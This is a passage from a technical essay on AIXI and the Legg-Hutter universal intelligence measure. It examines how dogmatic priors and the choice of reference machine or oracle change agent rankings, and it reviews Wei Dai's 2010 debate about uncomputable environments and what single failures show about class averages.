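If ε is 0.01, departing from π has an expected reward of at most 0.0099. If π is "do nothing" and has an expected reward of 0.02, AIXI does nothing, even if another action would really earn a reward of 1 forever.

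Accurate forecasts along its own history don't help AIXI here, because it never takes the actions that it wrongly expects to go badly. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. If the policy π is right only on every third bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI copy π and do worse than random guessing.

With discounting, AIXI only has to copy π for a limited time to get almost the same value. If γ is 0.9, the cycles after the first 44 account for less than 1% of the total discount weight. There are only finitely many histories of up to 44 cycles, and π's expected future reward under ξ is positive after each of them, so a low enough threshold makes AIXI copy π for all 44 cycles. AIXI's value is then within 0.01 of π's in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

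Leike and Hutter chose a policy π with nearly the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score and used it to make a version of AIXI that also has nearly the lowest score. Under the dogmatic weights, that version has the highest score by definition, and π scores within 0.01 of it. The same method works for any computable policy, so even "do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy with the right weights.

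Leike and Hutter also constructed a machine on which every policy gets the same score if only the first *m* rewards count. The first *m* bits of each program determine which of the agent's actions the machine reverses before passing them to the rest of the program. Each pattern of reversals has the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the rest of the program receives every sequence of *m* actions with equal weight. On average, the agent's actions have no effect on its rewards, as with the coin-toss measure.

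### The same arguments with an oracle

Allowing programs to query an oracle adds some uncomputable environments but does not make the weights less arbitrary. The convergence argument requires only a list of environments whose weights have a finite total, so it works unchanged for every oracle and for descriptions in set theory. The argument doesn't apply to the coin-toss measure, which gives each individual environment a weight of zero.

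Hibbard's machine also works if the ordinary machine inside it can query O. If O is a halting oracle, Hibbard's machine can give half the weight to the game of guessing whether program *n* halts, so that the score mostly measures skill at this game. The environment built from a table still needs only *n* stored actions and doesn't use the oracle. The environment that depends on the first action doesn't use it either, and is even simpler.

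The proof for the dogmatic prior requires the class to contain ν. The class contains ν if it includes every environment whose probabilities a program with O can approximate from below, because it then also contains the mixture. A class of environments that are fully computable with O does not contain its own mixture, but we can build a separate version of each environment that penalizes departures from π and move most of the original's weight to that version. In both cases π can be any policy computable with O, so a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow even some uncomputable policies.

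The choice of oracle can matter more than the choice of machine. Any two ordinary universal machines can simulate each other, so they give positive weight to the same environments. A machine without a halting oracle cannot simulate one with it, so the difference between their predictors' losses can grow without limit, as the example of Chaitin's constant showed.

### Restricting the choice to natural machines

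One reply is that nobody would seriously use such contrived machines. Legg and Hutter reported in *Universal Intelligence* that natural choices of machine had little effect on the ranking of some simple agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states.

We can calculate how large agent A's lead over agent B must be to guarantee that A stays ahead when we switch between similar machines. We add up A's weighted advantages in the environments where A does better, and separately add up B's in the environments where B does better. If each machine can simulate the other with at most *c* extra bits, switching machines changes each total by at most a factor of 2^c. A therefore stays ahead if its total is more than 2^(2c) times B's. Even for *c* = 10, that factor is over a million, so the guarantee covers only very one-sided comparisons.

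Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and a reference machine can imitate each other with short programs. This excludes the machine on which every policy ties if *m* is large, because that machine needs up to *m* extra bits to imitate the reference machine. But a machine with a dogmatic prior needs only about −log₂ ε bits to do so, or about 7 if ε is 0.01. The reference machine can imitate the dogmatic machine with a program that describes the reference machine, π and ε, and this program is short if all three are simple. The requirement therefore allows a dogmatic prior for "do nothing". Leike and Hutter themselves object that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

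Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose a different requirement, that the machine be symmetric. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an environment's mirror image reverses the sign of every reward. On a symmetric machine, an environment and its mirror image have equally long programs. A machine can be made symmetric by starting each program with an extra bit that determines whether to reverse the rewards. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 0, because its score in each environment cancels its score in the mirror image.

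Requiring a symmetric machine rules out some of the manipulation. If we replace rewards of 0 with −1 in HeavenHell, its two environments are mirror images, so a symmetric machine must weight them equally and cannot favour either first action. But a symmetric version of Hibbard's machine can still give a quarter of the weight to almost any environment we choose and another quarter to its mirror image.

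Hibbard suggests defining environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score, and the numerical operations make the environments more like the physical world. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) likewise suggests that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is as likely in the test as in reality. This would make the score more useful, but it requires estimating those probabilities, which is especially hard for uncomputable environments because no finite record can show that an environment is uncomputable.

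### Averaging over machines

One could also average over all universal machines, giving less weight to unnatural ones. This requires a probability distribution over machines, which Müller tried to derive from how easily they imitate each other. For example, the machine that prints *s* for the program 0 can imitate the ordinary machine after reading a single 1, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the first.

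Müller turned this into a random walk between machines. After a machine has read some bits of its program, it treats the remaining bits as another machine would, so each new random bit moves the walk from one machine to the next. The walk follows only bits that lead to universal machines. If it had a stationary distribution, in which each machine's probability stays the same from one step to the next, these probabilities would be natural weights.

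Müller proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. The proof constructs an infinite sequence of machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that approaches 1 so quickly that the walk can follow the sequence forever without returning. Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but someone has to choose the set. Müller argues that some ambiguity will remain in any approach, because renaming all the output strings gives an equally good set of machines.

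Leike and Hutter's objection would apply even to a successful average, because averaging the weights from several machines produces another set of weights, which depends on the distribution chosen over machines.

### Learning before the test

For predictors, enough data outweighs the choice of reference machine, so one might let agents learn before scoring them. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, very powerful agents such as AIXI score highly on any reference machine if they can train on samples before the test, but the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents. Training on samples helps an agent adapt to the test's weights but doesn't show that those weights are right.

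The ranking still depends on the initial weights even if we update them with everything that people have observed so far, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability it gave to those observations. For any finite record, there is an environment that reproduces the record exactly and then gives a reward of either 0 forever or 1 forever, depending on the agent's next action. We can again choose initial weights that give this environment 99% of the total, and updating on the record will not reduce its share.

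Training has the same limitation against a dogmatic prior. If someone makes the agent depart from π and it still receives a reward, this rules out ν, but not an environment that punishes departures only after training has ended. We may find such an environment implausible, but that judgement is what the weights are supposed to express.

### Weights as a point of view

Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine may be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs, for example, would measure skill at chess. Leike and Hutter conclude, more negatively, that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

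On either view, a claim that one agent scores higher than another is incomplete until we name the machine and, for uncomputable environments, the oracle. After that, the scores have definite values, although usually nobody can calculate them exactly. But we cannot use the scores to settle a disagreement about the weights, such as which of the two HeavenHell environments should count for more.

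## What one failure shows about a whole class

Dai's betting game, the contrary sequence and Hibbard's environment are single environments in which M or AIXI does badly. One such example can refute a claim about every environment, but it may hardly change the average over a class. In a 2010 online argument, Dai attacked a claim about every environment, while his critic defended a claim about the average.

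### A human who knows the game

The argument took place in the comments on Dai's post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), which asks why humans can make progress in philosophy at all. Dai contrasted humans with an agent that maximises expected reward using Solomonoff's weights and could never discover that those weights were wrong. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI would predict as well as any human, even about a black box that solves the halting problem, because its mixture includes the human's method. Dai pointed to his betting game with busy beaver run lengths, in which he thought a human who always bets on 1 would do infinitely better than AIXI.

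A commenter objected that the human has an unfair advantage, because the human knows that the game uses busy beaver numbers and that these grow very fast, while AIXI has to start "as if from a blank canvas". The commenter accepted that AIXI might lose this particular game, but thought it "would beat the human across the space of possible worlds". The commenter added that AIXI can do well without the true hypothesis, because many simpler programs also predict long runs of ones.

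Dai agreed that it was a deep problem how a human could come to believe, without inside knowledge, that a sequence consists of busy beaver numbers. He compared it to telling a real halting oracle from an impostor. Another commenter had suggested an impostor that recognises that a program halts only if some formal system S contains a proof of this shorter than 3^^^3 bits. Dai proposed testing it with a program P that searches all these proofs for one showing that P itself halts. P loops forever if it finds one and halts otherwise. If S proves only true statements, there is no such proof, so P halts and the impostor fails to recognise that it does. But the test works only if the questioner can guess S or a stronger system. The commenter asked how anyone could be sure they hadn't missed a system.

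Dai thought the human's advantage was irrelevant. He described the usual argument for AIXI as being that, in a computable environment, it does at least as well in the long run as any computable agent, even one with inside knowledge. He took Yudkowsky and others to be extending this claim to uncomputable environments, and offered the game as a counterexample to the extended claim.

The critic answered that even if the example worked, it gave no reason to think the human would do better across uncomputable worlds in general. Dai thought an improvement on AIXI would be easy to find, given the same computing power. If the modified agent saw increasingly large numbers that no short program could explain, it would give some weight to the hypothesis that they were busy beaver numbers, and it would compare payoffs by symbolic reasoning. Dai first wrote that this would "surely" be an improvement across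 all possible uncomputable universes, then withdrew the word and said he had to think more carefully.

The critic replied that such a change could help AIXI in some environments only by making it do worse in others that look similar. For example, a person who sees a few zeros and then a long run of ones might suspect that the run's length is a busy beaver number, when it is 3^^^3 minus the person's telephone number.

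Neither of them said how much weight each uncomputable world should get, so neither claim about the average over those worlds has a definite meaning yet. For computable worlds and AIXI's own weights, the critic's claim is true by definition, since no policy has a higher average than AIXI.

### Claims about every environment

A single failure refutes the claim that AIXI does at least as well as every computable rival in every environment. The claim covers all environments and all computable rivals, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the environment is or how the rival got its strategy. Dai's reply to the critic was therefore logically sound.

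His example is less secure because he did not prove that AIXI keeps losing the betting game forever. The contrary sequence is a safer example if we count errors. Neither example refutes the log-loss theorem, and Yudkowsky's 2010 claim was about predictions, not betting payoffs.

Another commenter proposed an example in which AIXI might fail at prediction itself. A hypercomputer prints the values of an uncomputable function, and a program calculates the tightest bounds on each value that any program can prove. The commenter thought a mind using these bounds might predict better than AIXI, but suspected the example was broken. If the mind uses a computable rule to turn the bounds into forecasts, the log-loss theorem applies to it as it does to any other computable rival.

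For agents whose actions change what happens next, one of the two HeavenHell environments is enough to refute the claim, and both are computable. Dai's version of the usual case for AIXI is therefore too strong even for computable environments.

One success can refute the claim that an agent fails in every uncomputable environment. A commenter wrote that an agent with Solomonoff's weights would be "screwed forever" in an uncomputable universe, whatever data came in, but later withdrew the claim. The game of guessing whether program *n* halts is a counterexample, because M predicts its answers well.

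### Weight times gap

A class average gives each failure a definite price. For two policies A and B,

average of A − average of B = Σ w(μ) · (V(A, μ) − V(B, μ)),

where w(μ) is the weight of environment μ. A failure in one environment therefore changes the comparison by its weight times the gap between the two values.

Suppose A loses to B by 1, the largest possible gap, in an environment of weight 2^(−20). A also beats B by 0.01 in a set of environments with total weight 2^(−10), and the two tie everywhere else. Relative to B's average, the failure lowers A's by about 0.00000095, while the small gains raise it by about 0.0000098. The loss is about a tenth of the gain, so A still has the higher average.

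If the failure has a weight of 2^(−3) instead, A loses 0.125, which is 12,800 times the gain, and B wins. A much smaller change would also have reversed the result. If an environment's weight is 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its shortest program, A stays ahead when the program for the environment where it fails has 17 bits but falls behind when it has 16.

One failure settles the comparison, whatever happens in the other environments, only if it occurs in an environment with enough weight. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and A trails by *g* in an environment of weight *w*. At best, A leads by 1 in all the others, which contributes 1 − *w* to its average lead. A is therefore certain to lose only if *w* · *g* is greater than 1 − *w*, that is, if *w* is greater than 1/(1 + *g*). A gap of 1 requires more than half the total weight, and a gap of 0.5 more than two thirds. Hibbard's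 contrived machines can concentrate the weight this much, but most weightings spread it more widely.

The result of Dai's game also depends on how we add up rewards. With γ = 0.9, the zeros in rounds 2 and 9 carry 9% and 4.3% of the total discount weight, so "always bet 0" has a value of about 0.13, while "always bet 1" has a value of 2^(−100). On any ordinary machine, a player who uses M's forecasts also bets on 0 in those rounds, because M gives 0 a probability far above the required 2^(−100). The player's later mistakes can lower its value by at most 2^(−100) in total. By this measure, AIXI scores higher than the human, even though Dai designed the game for AIXI to lose.

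Dai was thinking of undiscounted winnings, which can grow without limit. If the gap has no limit, a small weight no longer guarantees a small effect. For example, a loss of a million at a weight of 2^(−20) lowers the average by almost 1.

### Environments with weight zero

If a measure gives each individual environment a weight of zero, a failure in one of them does not change the average. Failures in countably many environments don't change it either, because their total weight is still zero. Under a non-principal ultrafilter, any finite number of failures likewise has no effect.

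We can use such a measure to test the critic's claim about uncomputable worlds. If we keep the payoffs of Dai's game but let fair coin tosses determine the sequence, almost every resulting sequence is uncomputable. A player who always bets on 1 still earns 2^(−100) per round, while one who always bets on 0 earns an average of one half. M's forecasts approach one half on almost every such sequence, so a player who uses them soon bets on 0 in every round and, on average, earns far more than the player who always bets on 1. The class includes the busy beaver sequence, but that sequence has no effect on the average.

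This is consistent with the earlier result that every policy has the same average when coin tosses determine the reward table. Here the coin tosses determine only the symbols, and a correct bet on 0 earns far more reward than a bet on 1.

The calculation supports the critic if the human always bets on 1. It doesn't show that AIXI beats a human who adapts to the sequence, because that person would also bet on 0. Nor does it justify generating the worlds by coin tosses, which makes almost all of them patternless.

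### The price of preparing for busy beavers

The critic was right that AIXI cannot adopt Dai's rule without some loss. No change can raise AIXI's average under its own weights, but we can calculate a limit on how much a change of this kind can lower that average.

Suppose we move 1% of the weight to an environment ν with busy beaver run lengths and leave 99% on the old mixture ξ. Let the modified agent choose the best policy for the new weights. Since AIXI's own policy was also available,

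0.99 · (loss in ξ) ≤ 0.01 · (gain in ν),

where both amounts compare the modified agent with AIXI. The gain cannot exceed 1, so the modified agent's average under the old weights falls by at most 1/99, or about 0.01. Whatever it gives up there, it gains at least 99 times as much in ν. This holds for agents whose actions affect what happens next, but it limits only the average. In a single environment with a small weight, the modified agent may still do far worse than AIXI.

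Predictors have a stronger guarantee. If we mix M with the busy beaver hypothesis in the same proportions, the new predictor gives every sequence at least 99% of the probability that M gives it. Its total log loss on any sequence is therefore at most 0.0145 bits greater than M's. On the busy beaver sequence, its total loss is at most 6.64 bits, whereas M's loss grows without limit because no program prints the sequence.

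The change therefore has little downside if we only want to handle this one hypothesis. The new predictor must be able to calculate busy beaver numbers, but Dai's condition allows this, since a halting oracle is enough and M is uncomputable too. Dai's claim is much broader because it covers all possible uncomputable universes, and no mixture can give each of them its own share of the weight.

The telephone example shows what the critic meant by environments that look similar. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to write down, and 3^^^3 takes only a few more. M therefore assigns a probability well above 2^(−100) to a 0 after a run of length 3^^^3 minus that number, and a player who uses M bets on 0 and wins 1. That player loses less than 1 in total on mistaken bets during the run, so "always bet 1" falls behind. There are ten billion such environments, one for each ten-digit number. If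 their descriptions are equally long, together they have about as much weight as one environment whose description is 33 bits shorter.

### When a failure spreads

We learn more from a single failure when we know its cause. In the Two Coins Game with 90% heads, "always guess 1" trails "always guess 2" by 0.63. If we spread the weight evenly over θ, the probability of heads, this game has weight zero. But "always guess 1" fails there because two heads are more likely than one, which is true for every θ above 2/3, so the same failure occurs in a third of the class.

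The averages also depend on the other two thirds of the games. In the class average, games with θ above 2/3 give "always guess 2" a lead of 4/27, or about 0.148, and the remaining games give "always guess 1" an equal lead, so both policies average one third. If we include only games with θ of at least one half, most of the second lead disappears. "Always guess 1" still averages one third, but "always guess 2" averages about 0.58.

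To draw a conclusion about the class from one failure, we need to know which other environments share its cause, how much weight they have, and what the agent gains elsewhere. AIXI's failures can also be widespread. If it gives up on an action too early, it does worse in every environment where that action later becomes valuable. Under AIXI's own weights, its gains elsewhere must at least make up for these losses, because no other agent has a higher average, but they may not do so under other weights.

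In the comments on his post, Dai suggested that humans might have a single ability to philosophise that is enough to overcome all their blind spots. A commenter suggested instead that humans use many unrelated rules of thumb, so there is no area where all of them fail together. If so, the failure of one rule would be little evidence that the others fail. When Dai asked what would decide between rules that disagree, the commenter suggested that some might carry more weight than others, but admitted that there was no evidence for this account. An agent that bases every decision on one mixture is more vulnerable to failures with a shared cause, since a badly chosen weight can affect all its decisions.

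If A is not Pareto optimal, some rival B does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so B has a higher average under any weights that are positive in the environments where B does better. Leike and Hutter's theorem rules this out in a class that contains every computable environment, but the environment where A does better than B may have a tiny weight. If its program has to store a history with 1,000 random bits, for instance, its weight will be around 2^(−1000), so A's gain there offsets almost none of a large loss elsewhere.

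If we judge an agent by its worst case, failure in one environment affects the verdict on the whole class, whatever that environment's weight. Confidence intervals are held to a similar standard. A method for finding a 90% interval for a coin's bias must produce an interval that contains the true bias at least 90% of the time, whatever the bias is. A method that succeeds only 80% of the time for one particular bias does not meet this standard. One participant in an online discussion compared this approach to a minimax strategy, which secures the best result against the most hostile opponent but does not take risks to exploit a weak one.

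Even then, an agent's failure ranks it below another agent only if the other's worst case is better. In a large class this can't happen, because every agent's minimum value is 0.

### Every deterministic agent has a contrary environment

An environment that defeats AIXI cannot show that another deterministic agent is better, because we can construct such an environment for any deterministic agent. If there are two possible actions, the environment gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent would take and 1 for the other. This environment is well defined even if the agent is uncomputable.

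The human in Dai's game has the same weakness. A human who always bets on 1 earns only 2^(−100) per round on an endless sequence of zeros, while anyone who bets on 0 earns 1. This sequence has a very short program, so a player who uses M learns it almost immediately. A more sophisticated rule would switch to 0, and might also recognise busy beaver numbers. But if the rule is deterministic, another environment can reward the opposite choice every time. Random choices offer some protection, since an agent that picks each action with probability one half has value one half in all these environments.

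If the human guesses symbols by a computable rule, the sequence that always contradicts the rule is also computable, as in Putnam's argument. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, M makes at most about 1,000 errors plus a constant on that sequence, while the human gets every symbol wrong. The sequence that always contradicts M is uncomputable. The Legg-Hutter score therefore gives positive weight to the environment that contradicts the human and no weight to the one that contradicts M.

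This apparent argument in favour of M comes from the choice of class. If we use descriptions with a strong enough oracle, M's contrary sequence has a short description because M has a short definition. The human's contrary sequence might take billions of bits to describe, if the rule includes everything the person knows. In that case, M's failure has far more weight than the human's.

Practical agents cannot avoid failures either. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) outlines negative results for learners that could actually be run, and concludes that no general learner of this kind can learn all computable data. We therefore know before any test that every such learner fails on some computable data. To choose between two of them, we need to know where they fail and how much those environments matter.

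A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* likewise argued that every system of description leaves something out, so Dai had given no evidence for any particular alternative to computability.

### A high average and the actual environment

A high class average also implies little about how an agent does in any one environment. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and an agent averages 0.99, which is 0.01 below the maximum. A single environment could account for the whole shortfall. In an environment with a six-bit program and weight 1/64, the agent's value must be at least 0.36. With a seven-bit program the weight is less than 0.01, so the agent's value could be 0. The same is true of environments with longer programs, which include anything as complicated as the world we live in.

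The average does limit the total weight of the failures. The environments where this agent's value is at most 0.5 have a combined weight of no more than 0.02. If we treat the weights as the probabilities that each environment is the actual one, we can be at least 98% confident that the agent's value will exceed 0.5, but someone who rejects the weights has no reason to share that confidence.

In the online discussion *frequentist magic vs bayesian magic*, a commenter raised a similar worry about guarantees in the limit. An agent might eventually reach a good success rate, but only after Graham's number of bad guesses, which is far more than 3^^^3. Such a guarantee would be useless for almost any purpose. The commenter also noted that the optimality results no longer apply if we replace Kolmogorov complexity with a real compression program, though a good compressor would probably still do well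 in practice.

Another participant objected to the class average itself, arguing that we should not want an agent that is optimal on average over all computable environments if it does worse in our own, which they thought almost certain. Someone replied that we could give the agent all our past observations. It would then be optimal on average over the computable environments consistent with our history, which seemed a much more desirable goal.

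The Two Coins Game shows how much this can help. Suppose the fair game starts with nine tenths of the weight and the game with 90% heads starts with one tenth, so "always guess 1" has the higher average at first. If both coins then land heads in three straight rounds, the biased game's weight relative to the fair game's rises by a factor of (0.81/0.25)³, or about 34, which gives the biased game 79% of the weight. "Always guess 2" now averages 0.69 over future rounds, and "always guess 1" averages 0.25.

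The objector accepted that past observations would help but doubted that anyone could supply them in a usable form. Much human knowledge is implicit, and a large archive of text would at first look to AIXI like a long string of characters unconnected to its other observations. The other participant answered that learning any format adds only a fixed overhead, so we could give the agent the raw contents of the Internet Archive. It would still do badly in some environments consistent with our history, but mostly in the unlikely ones, as we would want.

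The objector eventually conceded that an agent with enough knowledge, in a form it could learn quickly, would make better inferences than humans. But this would not help a computable version of AIXI much until people had done much more work to connect the archive to the agent's observations. A fixed overhead that is negligible for an agent with unlimited computing power may be far too large for one that has to finish its calculations.

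Updating on past observations also cannot restore an environment that the original weights left out, because a weight of zero stays zero. If our world is uncomputable and we start with the Legg-Hutter weights, the updated average still covers only computable worlds that fit our history. Some of them may resemble ours closely enough for the agent to do well, but the average does not include the agent's value in our world.
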